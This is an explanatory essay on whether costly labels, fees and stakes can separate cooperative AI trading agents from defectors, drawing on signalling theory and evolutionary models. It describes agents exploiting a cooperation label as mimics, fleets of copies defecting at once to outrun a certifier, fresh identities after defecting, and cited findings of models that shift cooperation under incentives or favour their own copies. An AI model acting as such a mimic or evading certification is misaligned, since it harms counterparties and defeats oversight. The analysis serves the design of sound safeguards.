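# Costly cooperation certificates for AI agents, and whether they hold for successor models

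## The problem of telling cooperative agents from defectors

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that act on other systems for an owner, for example to search, negotiate, buy or sign up for services. Agents with different owners increasingly deal with one another, and each has to decide how far to trust an agent it has not dealt with before. One proposal is a costly certificate that is worth obtaining only for agents that return cooperation. It is unclear whether such a certificate would keep out agents that take without giving, and whether it would still mean anything after someone retrained or copied the certified model.

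Suppose a manufacturer's agent needs a set of machine readings cleaned by the evening, and an unknown supplier's agent on a shared platform offers to do the work. The fee depends on how much of the data the manufacturer ends up using. The supplier's agent can check every record, or check a sample and claim to have checked them all. The manufacturer's agent can report the usage honestly or understate it. A side that is careful or honest gives something up, and the other side gains more than that, but neither agent can see what the other has done until the deal is over.

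Trade between agents has already begun on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval. In parallel runs, the company gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, but participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, so owners may not notice when their agent does badly. Anthropic did not make this market especially adversarial, and warns that agents trading for corporations may face very different incentives.

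*AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that Amazon now lets companies give agents a budget and have them buy software without waiting for approval. To vet a vendor, an agent can read documents such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the vendor's security controls. That report is evidence about how the vendor protects data, but it doesn't show how the vendor's agent would behave in a deal.

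### The donation game

Game theorists reduce a deal of this kind to the donation game. Each of two players chooses whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper an amount c and gives the partner a larger amount b, while refusing costs nothing and gives nothing. With c = 1 and b = 3, the first player's payoffs are:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 2 | −1 |
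| First player refuses | 3 | 0 |

The first player does one unit better by refusing, whatever the partner does. Refusing yields 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner refuses. The partner has the same payoffs, so both refuse and get 0, when each could have had 2. In a single meeting this is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone), as *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) sets out. Recent language models mostly refuse in such games too. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes CoopEval, a benchmark in which six models play one another in social dilemmas. Without anything to support cooperation, their average score was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is the outcome when everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

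Cooperation can be the better choice when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that after each deal the same two agents meet again with probability w, and that the partner helps until it is first betrayed and never afterwards. An agent that always helps can expect a total of 2/(1 − w), while one that defects at once gets 3 and then nothing, so helping is the better choice if w is above one third. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, calls this mechanism direct reciprocity and distinguishes it from indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation. Direct reciprocity doesn't help when an agent never meets the same supplier twice, which may happen when it shops across a large platform.

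### Why conditional cooperation needs information

A conditional cooperator cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and stops when they do not. A defector benefits from others' cooperation without returning it. Both types are common among people. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* reports an experiment in which 96 subjects stated how much they would pay into a common pot for each possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters classified 51 subjects as conditional cooperators because their stated amounts rose reliably with the others' average. Another 20 were free riders, who would give almost nothing whatever the others gave, and the remaining 25 fitted neither description.

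Suppose half the agents in a population are conditional cooperators and half are defectors, and they meet at random, once each, knowing nothing about one another. If the cooperators help every stranger, they average 0.5 per meeting (2 half the time, −1 the other half), while the defectors average 1.5. Helping strangers leaves a cooperator better off than staying away only if cooperators make up more than c/b of the population, which is a third here. This three-to-one ratio of benefit to cost is generous. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), many real opportunities for cooperation have a ratio between one and two. At 1.5, the required share of cooperators rises to two thirds.

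If cooperators can recognise their partners' types, they help other cooperators and refuse to help defectors. Cooperators then average a payoff of 1 and defectors 0, although no agent has changed its disposition. This works only if recognition is mutual. An agent that knows its partner will help can still get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, but it is deterred because partners who can identify a defector will refuse to help it.

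Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested the extreme case, in which every player's strategy is a text that the others can read. A language model read both players' texts and decided whether one player would share a sum with the other or take it. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters consistently outperformed the others across a wide range of payoffs. Few owners of commercial agents would want to publish their agents' instructions, since a negotiating agent is easy to exploit when its limits are public, so their partners need some substitute for reading the strategy.

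### What a label is

The substitute discussed here is a visible label that any partner can check, showing that a certifier has tested the agent and found it to be a conditional cooperator. The certifier also grants, renews or withdraws the label. A defector that carries the label is called a mimic. If the label were free, defectors would quickly adopt it, because a mimic gets a payoff of 3 from every conditional cooperator that trusts the label. The label therefore has to cost a defector more than the defector gains from it.

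A reputation differs from a label because it is a record of past acts. In the simulations of *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016), conditional cooperators give up some of their payoff to learn which partners are in good standing, and they help those partners. A new agent has no such record. An old record can also mislead, because an owner can keep the agent's name and change the model behind it. When Tewolde and colleagues tested language models, records helped less than repeated play. Showing each agent its partner's recent interactions raised the average score to 0.321, compared with 0.587 when the same two agents met repeatedly. Adding the history of the partner's earlier partners lowered the average to 0.227. One possible explanation, according to Tewolde and colleagues, is that the agents had trouble working out what a history predicts.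 A label would leave less to interpret, but the benchmark did not include one.

Proof of identity shows who is behind an agent, but not whether the agent will cooperate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls linking an agent to a person or company "identity binding" and compares it to the license plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. Identity binding gives an injured party someone to pursue. But a defector can have a genuine owner, and pursuing that owner over a small loss may cost more than the loss.

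An agent can also announce that it cooperates with cooperators, but a defector can just as easily say the same. Chan and colleagues make the same point about developers and users who vouch for their own agents, since counterparties may be unable to assess the claim. They add that one can sometimes inspect the work instead, as when a buyer runs software to verify an agent's code. If the buyer can do this cheaply before paying, it has little need of a label.

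### Certificates in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*

Chan and colleagues propose certificates containing claims about an agent's behaviour or properties, which counterparties could view before dealing with it. The scheme is based on the certificates that websites use to prove to browsers that they control their domains. The claims could cover more than cooperation, including the tools an agent can use, its capabilities, how much autonomy its owner has authorised, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. A user, the company deploying the agent or an outside auditor could make them. Certificates could encourage cooperation through what Chan and colleagues call "races to the top", in which developers have a reason to build agents with prosocial properties if other agents can choose to deal only with those certified as having them.

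They acknowledge that some properties may be impossible to verify, or verifiable only by intrusive means such as reading an agent's interaction logs, and that a certificate for something nobody can establish would create a false sense of security. They recommend that certificates contain only what current science can support, and they doubt that this science can usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety constraint. Whether an agent will keep cooperating with cooperators seems similarly hard to certify, since it also concerns future conduct in situations that no test has covered.

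Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, sold privacy certification to websites, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence published by Edelman in 2009 that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In the terms used here, the seal had attracted mimics, and visitors who relied on it would have done better to avoid the sites that carried it.

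Two of the questions they leave open matter especially for models that change: how a counterparty can verify that a certificate belongs to the particular agent it is dealing with, and when to revoke a certificate, since claims about future behaviour may become outdated as an agent keeps operating. They also observe that certifying the companies that develop or host agents may achieve little if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

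### How one model becomes another

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers rarely need to train a model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing one, which changes its weights by training it further on new data. They can distil it, which means training a different model on its outputs, so that the new model picks up behaviour without receiving the weights. Or they can copy the weights unchanged and run them under new instructions.

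The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring descent between models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees on the site and found that models in the same family resemble one another significantly. Under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a model is derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged with other models or quantized (stored at lower precision). This definition excludes a student distilled into fresh weights, although such a student may behave much like its teacher.

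A certificate tied only to a model's weights would not be enough, because new instructions can change the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models choose between packages of tasks that paid credits to themselves and to another model. When the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on the model's average credits, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became much less willing to give anything up for its partner, and Claude Fable 5.1, which had been generous to nearly every partner, began to favour copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models' cooperative dispositions are not very "sticky", though they expect developers to build more durable ones into future agents.

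Two processes act like reproduction for AI models. Owners can run more copies of a successful model, and developers can choose it as the base or the teacher of the next one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the second process to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, take up a distinction by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. A developer who picks certified models as parents is working in a breeder setting. On an open platform, people may copy the agents that earn the highest payoffs, and defectors earn more than cooperators when agents have no information about their partners.

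### Sorting benefit and selection benefit

A working label could help in two ways. The first, the sorting benefit, is the gain from matching cooperators with each other now. In the half-and-half population above, cooperators earned 0.5 per meeting when they helped everyone and 1 when they could recognise defectors. If labelled agents could also seek one another out, they would earn 2 per meeting, minus the cost of the label. This benefit doesn't require successors to resemble their parents, because a platform could get all of it by testing every new model from scratch.

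The selection benefit is the increase in the share of cooperators over model generations that results from developers choosing labelled models as parents. It depends on successors inheriting their parents' disposition. The transmission rate is the share of a certified model's successors that keep its disposition. If this rate is 0.9 and no defector's successor becomes cooperative, 100 new models will include 45 conditional cooperators when half of them have certified parents. If the label leads developers to use certified parents for 80 of the 100, there will be 72 conditional cooperators, a selection benefit of 27. There is no benefit if the successors of certified models are no more likely to cooperate than those of other models. There is some reason to be cautious about the transmission rate, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*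 (2026) found that cooperation differed across model generations as well as across providers, although successive releases do not necessarily descend directly from one another.

The label can also become less reliable for telling cooperators from defectors if successors receive it automatically. A fine-tuned model that keeps its parent's label but loses its parent's disposition to cooperate may exploit labelled partners as a mimic does, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

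No study appears to have tested the full mechanism on AI systems. A test would have to offer agents a costly label, let holders and non-holders trade, build new models from those that did well, and measure how many of the new models still cooperate with cooperators. The nearest work is theoretical. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulate agents that inherit both a tendency to send costly signals and a rule for responding to others' signals. Signals that win cooperation spread, and in the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the donation game, their success then attracts exploitation. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), model "children" copy the beliefs of parents chosen for fitness, with errors at a fixed rate. Both simulations assume the inheritance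 that a test on real models would have to measure. CoopEval uses real language models, but it compares repetition, reputation, contracts and delegation to a mediator, none of which is a costly certificate.

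## When a costly label separates the two types

A label separates cooperators from defectors only if it costs cooperators less than it costs defectors, or benefits cooperators more. A high price alone is not enough, because a defector that stands to earn more from the label than a cooperator does will accept any price the cooperator accepts. Economists worked this out for job applicants and insurance customers, and biologists for animal displays, long before anyone proposed certifying software agents.

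### Education as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so it can only be useful as evidence of how productive a worker already is.

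Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip school if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive workers attend if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer then sees that the educated recruits are the productive ones and keeps the requirement. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types make different choices. The educated workers are signalling, which means bearing a cost that reveals their type.

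A requirement of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each productive worker 0.4 more. If the two groups are equally large, all the workers would prefer no signalling. Everyone would then earn the average wage of 1.5, while under signalling even the productive workers keep less than that after paying for their education. A label for cooperators offers more because sorting them is beneficial, but any cost beyond the minimum needed to sort them is still wasted.

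Spence also found pooling equilibria, in which both types make the same choice and the signal therefore doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the employer pays the average wage to educated applicants and treats all others as unproductive. If the two groups are equal in size and the education requirement is below half a unit, every worker buys the education, and nobody gains by being the only one to refuse. The same could happen with labels if platforms turned away all unlabelled agents and charged little for the label. Cooperators and defectors would both buy the label to get access, and platforms couldn't use it to tell them apart.

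A label can separate the two types only if it costs them different amounts, but a difference in cost is not sufficient. If schools sold education only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less productive workers, and three would cost the more productive workers more than they gained. A certifier that offers a single test at a single price could have the same problem.

### Insurance menus and screening

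In signalling, the informed side decides what cost to bear, whereas in screening the uninformed side sets terms that only one type will accept. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) describes the standard example, an insurance model by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. Insurers cannot see which customers are likely to have accidents, so they offer full cover at a high premium and a cheaper policy with a deductible, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves. Careful customers take the deductible because they expect to pay it rarely, while risky customers expect to pay it often and choose full cover. In equilibrium, the deductible is just large enough to deter risky customers from the cheaper policy.

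Both models work only if accepting more of the cost in return for better treatment is sufficiently less costly for the good type than for the bad type, which economists call the single-crossing condition. The models differ in how high the cost ends up. In Spence's market, any requirement between 1 and 2 can be stable, although the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that John Riley showed in 1975 that only the least costly of these outcomes survives if employers experiment with wages. A certifier that sets its own terms can aim for the least costly outcome from the start. Most label schemes would combine the two mechanisms, since the certifier chooses the terms and the owner decides whether to meet them.

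### Handicaps in biology

Biologists reached a similar condition by asking why animals believe one another's displays. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is credible because only a healthy bird can bear the burden of it. Many biologists doubted this handicap principle until Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In Grafen's model, males choose how much to advertise, and females infer their quality from the advertising. Advertising lowers a male's survival, but a higher assessment by females raises his mating success. The single-crossing condition holds if a given increase in advertising harms a poor male more than a good one, relative to what each gains from it. There is then a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly.

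The two types can also differ in how much they benefit. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) gives one example where the costs differ and one where the benefits do. Aggression costs a good fighter less than a poor one, because the good fighter is less likely to be injured. Begging may cost a hungry chick as much as a well-fed one, but the hungry chick benefits more from the food.

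Later work dropped the idea that honest signals have to be wasteful. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language*, showed that honesty depends on what a false signal would cost. If receivers can sometimes check a signal and punish liars, honest signallers may bear little or no cost, because in equilibrium hardly anyone lies and so hardly anyone is punished. Instead of charging a large fee for a label, a certifier could therefore charge a small one and heavily penalise holders who defect.

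Barclay and colleagues also distinguish signals of ability from signals of intent. A signal of intent is worth its cost to those who plan to stay and benefit from long cooperation, but not to those who plan to defect early or leave. They suggest this is why a costly apology is more convincing than a free one. In their model, one individual helps another at a cost, and the recipient then decides whether to trust the helper. Helping is worthwhile only for those who value the recipient enough to repay that trust later, and the help must be costlier when the temptation to betray is greater. Conditional cooperation is mostly a matter of intent, so a label for it should work better where agents can expect to deal with each other again.

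### A fee in the donation game

The calculations below apply these conditions to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. They are illustrative and do not come from a published model.

Suppose an owner pays a fee k for each labelled identity. Labelled cooperators help one another and refuse everyone else, so an agent without the label earns 0. In a single meeting with a labelled cooperator, another labelled cooperator earns 2 − k and a mimic earns 3 − k. Cooperators will pay no more than 2, and only a fee above 3 deters mimics, so no fee separates the two types. Other values of b and c give the same result, because the mimic always saves the cost of helping.

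The label would fail if its fee were 1. Once mimics make up a third of the labelled agents, a cooperator earns 2 in two thirds of its meetings and −1 in the rest. That averages 1 per meeting, which only just covers the fee. A mimic averages 2 and keeps 1 after the fee. As more mimics arrive, the cooperators leave first. George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot judge quality offer an average price and the owners of good cars withdraw.

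The result changes if the same two agents expect to meet for five rounds and each stops helping for good after a defection. A cooperator earns 10 − k, while a mimic that defects at once earns 3 − k and nothing afterwards. Any fee between 3 and 10 separates them. Both pay the same fee and differ only in what they gain, as with the hungry chick.

This works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If both agents know that there will be exactly five, a mimic can help for four rounds and defect in the fifth, earning 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 before the fee. A cooperator earns only 10, so the mimic can afford any fee that a cooperator can. Partners who foresee this will also defect in the fifth round. Helping in the fourth round then earns no reward in the fifth, so both agents defect in the fourth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

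If each round instead leads to another with probability 0.8, the expected number of rounds is still five, but the agent never knows that a round is the last. Whenever it considers defecting, it compares 3 now with an expected 10 from continuing to help. Helping for four rounds and then defecting brings 7.13 on average, because the relationship often ends before the agent can defect.

That figure also shows the limits of a low fee. A fee of 4 keeps out an agent that defects at the first opportunity, but one that waits four rounds before defecting would still net 3.13. That is less than a steady cooperator earns, so an owner who thinks ahead has no reason to run such an agent. A badly designed agent might still behave this way, and the fee would not keep it out.

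A fee can separate the two types whenever a cooperator's total gain, (b − c)/(1 − w), is larger than b, where w is the chance of another round. This simplifies to w > c/b, the same threshold of one third as in repeated play without a label. The label adds protection in the first round, when an unlabelled stranger might take 3 and disappear, but it does not create the incentive to cooperate over time.

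### Cheap replacement identities

A mimic that can disappear can also return under a new name. If identities are free, an agent that defects in every round under a fresh name earns 15 over five rounds, while a cooperator that keeps its name earns 10. If each new identity carries a fee of k, the defector earns 5(3 − k) and the cooperator earns 10 − k, so keeping one name earns more when k is above 1.25. A fee just above 1.25 is therefore enough to deter an owner who can choose either course, but a committed mimic buys a label at any fee below 3.

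Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player can see the history attached to a partner's current name. In every period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. If names are permanent, almost full cooperation is stable, with players refusing to help anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. If names are free, a defector can return under a new name, and nobody can distinguish them from a real newcomer.

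Cooperation survives in this model, but newcomers have to "pay their dues" by helping established players, who often defect against them in return. Established players then have something to lose, because taking a new name would mean going through this again. On eBay, for example, a seller may wait for a newcomer's check to clear but send goods to established buyers at once. If full cooperation is worth 1 per period, this arrangement is worth 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. The loss is about 5 percent when a tenth of the players leave each period, and 14 percent when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Agents that owners start and stop at will could have a much higher turnover than people on an auction site, which would make the loss larger.

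An entry fee can replace the dues and let established players trust newcomers straight away. It wastes nothing if the operator shares the money among the players, although those who leave early may not get their fee back. But the fee has to be high enough to deter the richest defector. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a tenth of the players leave each period and wealthy players feel a given payment only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would then have to exceed about 110 to stop a wealthy player from defecting and buying a new name. A poor player would stay out, because they can expect to gain only 10 from the whole game.

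In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature, so it knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. Players then defect against anyone without such an identifier, and full cooperation is possible without penalizing newcomers. For AI agents, the equivalent would be one label per owner, and the scheme would be only as reliable as the check that two owners are not the same company under different names.

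### A stake for single meetings

Many agents will meet only once, and for them no fee separates the two types, but a stake may. The owner deposits an amount F and loses it if the certifier finds that the agent has defected. The certifier catches a mimic with probability p and wrongly condemns a cooperator with probability f. In one meeting, a cooperator then earns 2 − k − fF on average, and a mimic earns 3 − k − pF.

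With a fee of 0.5, a stake of 6, p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the cooperator earns 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and the mimic earns 3 − 0.5 − 3 = −0.5. The label now separates the two types in a single meeting. A deductible separates insurance customers for the same reason. Both types accept the same possible loss, but the type more likely to incur it expects to lose more.

Wrongful forfeits eat into the cooperator's earnings and leave the mimic's unchanged:

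| Chance that an honest agent loses its stake (f) | Cooperator earns | Mimic earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

With a stake of 6, cooperators give up the label once f passes 0.25. A smaller stake lets them tolerate a slightly higher f, but it must stay above 5 to keep mimics out when p is 0.5. At f = 0.3, even a stake of 5 wipes out the cooperator's gain, so no stake works above that error rate. Missing more defections also makes the label attractive to mimics. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a mimic with a stake of 6 earns 0.1.

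In general, a suitable stake exists only if f/p is smaller than (2 − k)/(3 − k). An honest agent's risk of losing the stake must therefore be less than two thirds of a mimic's when there is no fee, and less than half when the fee is 1. When the scheme relies on a stake to deter mimics, a fee makes it more fragile, so the certifier has reason to charge no more than its testing costs.

The hard part is establishing who defected. When one agent says the data were clean and the other disagrees, a third party has to decide, and p and f measure how well it does so. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits of this kind in a footnote and observe that entry fees don't need a central authority, which many internet users would distrust.

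### What staking costs honest agents

The stake also has to grow with the business. A deposit of 6 discourages a mimic from stealing 3, but not from stealing 300. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore makes the stake a share of the money that an agent handles. In the paper's model, an agent gets more business as its reputation improves. In each period it can either serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take part of what they have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

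Reputation has two opposing effects here. An agent with a good name has more future income to lose, but it also has more money within reach. Gatta and colleagues derive a simple test of which effect is stronger when reputations change slowly. Let θ be the share of the business that the agent could steal, s the share it must stake, φ the share it earns as a fee, a the cost of tying up each unit of capital, and β the weight it gives to income one period later. Temptation grows with reputation if

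(θ − s)(1 − β) − φ + as

is positive, and shrinks if it is negative. With θ = 0.7, φ = 0.06, a = 0.03 and β = 0.9, all values from their numerical examples, the expression equals 0.01 without a stake. The most trusted agents are then the most tempted. With a stake of 20 percent it falls to −0.004, and a good reputation starts to work as a restraint. In their numerical solution for this case, a large enough stake removed every situation in which stealing paid.

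In most of their results, an agent that had to start over with a new identity after stealing found theft worthwhile in fewer situations than one that kept part of its record. A certifier that withdraws an agent's label should therefore be wary of letting the agent keep the standing it earned under that label.

Honest agents pay for this protection because they cannot use the staked capital for anything else. In the single-meeting example above, a capital cost of 10 percent on a stake of 6 would take another 0.6 from the cooperator and leave it with 0.3. Gatta and colleagues find that when capital is expensive enough (a greater than 1 − β), a larger stake can increase the temptation of agents with a lot of business, because it makes honest work less profitable. As long as the capital cost stays below the agent's fee income, the larger stake does not make theft the better choice where it wasn't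 already. They leave open what happens beyond that point, where too large a stake might do so.

They also show that an agent that always stays honest will never put more effort into its service when the stake rises, and may put in less. A better reputation brings in more business, but each unit of business earns less when the agent has to stake more capital against it. They therefore advise setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. They suggest letting agents earn a return on their deposits, or accepting assets that have few other uses.

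### Costs that make cooperation cheaper

A fee or a stake doesn't make it easier for an agent to cooperate. Lie-Panis and Hilbe's *Cooperation investments* studies investments that do make it easier, such as learning a partner's language or training for a role in a team. In their model, an actor meets a series of partners who decide whether to trust it. Some actors are patient and others care mostly about the present. An actor can invest k at the start to permanently lower its cost of returning trust.

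In the main example, a partner's trust is worth 1 to the actor. Returning it costs 0.9 without the investment and 0.5 with it. Patient actors value the next round at 0.75 of the present one, and impatient actors at 0.25. Without the investment, nobody returns trust, because even a patient actor would give up 0.9 to secure something worth 0.75. When partners can see who has invested, an investment costing between 0.25 and 1.5 separates the types. Below 0.25, impatient actors also gain by investing and then cheating the first partner. Above 1.5, investing is no longer worthwhile for patient actors.

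When partners cannot see the investment, patient actors will invest only up to 0.75, half as much as when it is visible. Partners then also have to trust an actor without knowing whether it is patient, which is worthwhile only if enough actors are. In simulations where 50 actors and 50 partners copied successful strategies, cooperation emerged over a wider range of costs when the investment was visible. But it emerged only at moderate rates, and it died out before costs reached the limit predicted by the equilibrium analysis.

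An AI agent's owner could make comparable investments, such as software that logs deliveries or checks data efficiently. Suppose such software halves the cost of helping in the donation game, from 1 to 0.5. Over five expected rounds, a cooperator now earns 12.5 − k instead of 10 − k, while a mimic that defects at once still earns 3 − k. The range of separating fees widens to between 3 and 12.5. In a single meeting, the cooperator earns 2.5 − k and the mimic 3 − k, so the investment alone still doesn't separate them.

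### Owners, models and copies

In all these signalling models, whoever pays for the signal also decides how to behave. With AI agents, the owner pays and the model acts. Charging the owner changes the model's behaviour only through what the owner does next, such as choosing a different model or writing different instructions. A fee or stake can therefore show that the owner expects to profit from cooperation, but the certifier still has to test whether the model will cooperate. A stake that covers everything done under the label would also make it risky for the owner to swap the certified model for another.

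Copying weakens a fee much more. Suppose a certifier charges 5 once for each model. An owner who runs a single mimic, which defects once and collects 3, loses 2. An owner who runs a thousand copies of it collects 3,000 for the same fee of 5. To deter that owner, the certifier would have to charge more than 3,000, which an honest owner whose copies each earn 10 could afford with a thousand copies but not with one. If the certifier instead charges 5 for each running copy, each mimic loses 2 again, but the certifier then has to know how many copies are running, and the owner has an incentive to understate the number.

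Revoking the label for all copies at once is more promising. A copy that defects instead of helping gains 1 in that round. If the certifier finds out and revokes every label, the owner loses the 8 that each copy could still have expected to gain, or about 8,000 in total. Revoking every label is also reasonable because one copy's defection is evidence about the others, since copies with the same weights and instructions are likely to behave alike.

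A mimic's owner gains more if its copies defect simultaneously. If they defect one after another and the certifier detects each defection immediately with probability 0.5, the owner can expect two defections, worth 6, before every copy loses its label. If all thousand defect in the same minute, the owner gains 3,000 before the first complaint arrives. A certifier could guard against this by limiting how many deals a new label can cover at one time, or by requiring a separate stake for each open deal.

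Collective revocation also makes the certifier's mistakes more damaging. If the certifier wrongly finds an honest copy guilty once in every thousand rounds, a fleet of a thousand honest copies has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful finding in each round. If a single finding revoked every label in a fleet, most honest owners of large fleets would soon lose theirs. Requiring, say, 20 findings in a round would avoid this almost entirely, since the honest fleet averages one per round. It would still catch a fleet of mimics, which would average about 500 at p = 0.5. But a threshold of 20 would let an owner cheat with a few copies at a time, so the certifier would have to set the threshold in proportion to the size of the fleet and keep separate stakes for individual deals.

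### Labels as entry barriers

A fee that only large owners can pay separates large owners from small ones, regardless of how their agents behave. This problem arises in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), which models who should decide whether a person's AI agent may operate that person's account on a platform. Zhang and Xu propose that a platform should lose its right to refuse an agent for being automated once the agent has met a verifiable standard of risk control. Platforms could still refuse agents that fail the standard.

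Their sorting proposition describes which agents will seek certification. Providers differ in how cheaply they can build a capable and compliant agent. The proposition assumes, without deriving it, that the net gain from certification always rises with this efficiency, which implies that only providers above some cutoff certify. But the types differ in their cost of compliance, not their willingness to cooperate, so a skilled provider with an exploitative agent could pass the cutoff while a less skilled but honest one fell short. For a cooperation label to sort by disposition, meeting the standard would have to be harder for defectors in particular, for example because the test catches them or because they expect to lose a stake.

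Zhang and Xu warn that sorting is useful only if the standard reflects real risks. A standard can become a barrier to entry if it is needlessly expensive, opaque or discriminatory, or if a platform controls it without outside review. A platform that sells its own agents would have an obvious motive to set such a standard. Their proposed safeguards include published standards, evidence-based refusals, a right of appeal and regular updates. They also want monitoring to continue after certification, because a noisy test will pass some unsafe agents and reject some good ones.

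## Population models in which label and disposition are inherited

Fees and stakes influence which agents an owner runs today, but whether a label keeps its meaning over model generations also depends on what successors inherit. Biologists and economists have modelled populations in which offspring inherit both a visible mark and a tendency to help others who carry it. In many of these models, cooperators who share a mark can invade a population of defectors, but they lose their advantage when some offspring carry the mark without the tendency. How long cooperation lasts depends mainly on how tightly the mark and the tendency are linked.

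### Green beards

In 1964, W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous mark, lets them recognise the mark in others, and makes them help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins later illustrated the idea with a green beard, and it became known as the green-beard effect. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2009) sets out when such a gene spreads. If a share p of the population carries the gene and individuals meet at random, a carrier meets another carrier with probability p. Each then helps the other, losing c and receiving b, so carriers gain p(b − c) per meeting on average, while individuals without the gene gain nothing. The gene spreads from any starting frequency as long as b is larger than c. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, carriers gain an average of 0.02 per meeting when they make up 1 percent of the population, and 1 when they make up half.

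An individual that has the beard but never helps gains pb, which is always more than the p(b − c) that a bearded helper gains. Gardner and West call such cheats "falsebeards" and show that selection favours them at every frequency. A green beard can therefore last only if something keeps the beard and the helping together.

In a few organisms, the label and the cooperative disposition do stay linked. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has a gene for a surface protein that sticks to copies of itself on other cells. Cells with the protein clump together into a cooperative fruiting body, leaving out cells without it. Cheating is barely possible, because the protein is both the label and the means of cooperating. In side-blotched lizards, separate genes control the males' blue throats and their cooperation in guarding mates, but strong selection for having both keeps the genes together.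 Most known examples come from microbes, where the path from gene to trait is short. Gardner and West doubt that such links explain much human cooperation. They criticise theories in which cooperators reveal themselves through behaviour such as smiling more, because defectors could smile too.

A label on an AI agent is more like the smile than the protein, because nothing physical ties it to the agent's behaviour. The closest equivalent of the protein is a strategy that partners can read. In Glass's experiment, for example, partners checked the same text that determined what the player did.

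### Secret handshakes

Economists call a similar idea the secret handshake. It comes from Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), which considers a population stuck in a stable but poor outcome and a mutant with a costless signal that the others ignore. The mutant treats non-signallers as everyone else does, so it loses nothing against them, and it plays the better outcome with other signallers. In a coordination game, where both sides do best by matching each other, the mutants take over and nobody gains by deviating afterwards. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they achieve cooperation only temporarily. When the same players meet repeatedly, Robson suggests that cooperation will eventually prevail.

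The handshake argument requires cooperators to coordinate on a signal that nobody else is using. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) explains that no such signal is left if the existing population already sends every available message. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) finds that even when cooperators have a handshake, cooperation can last only until the arrival of "defective handshakers", mutants that give the handshake and always defect.

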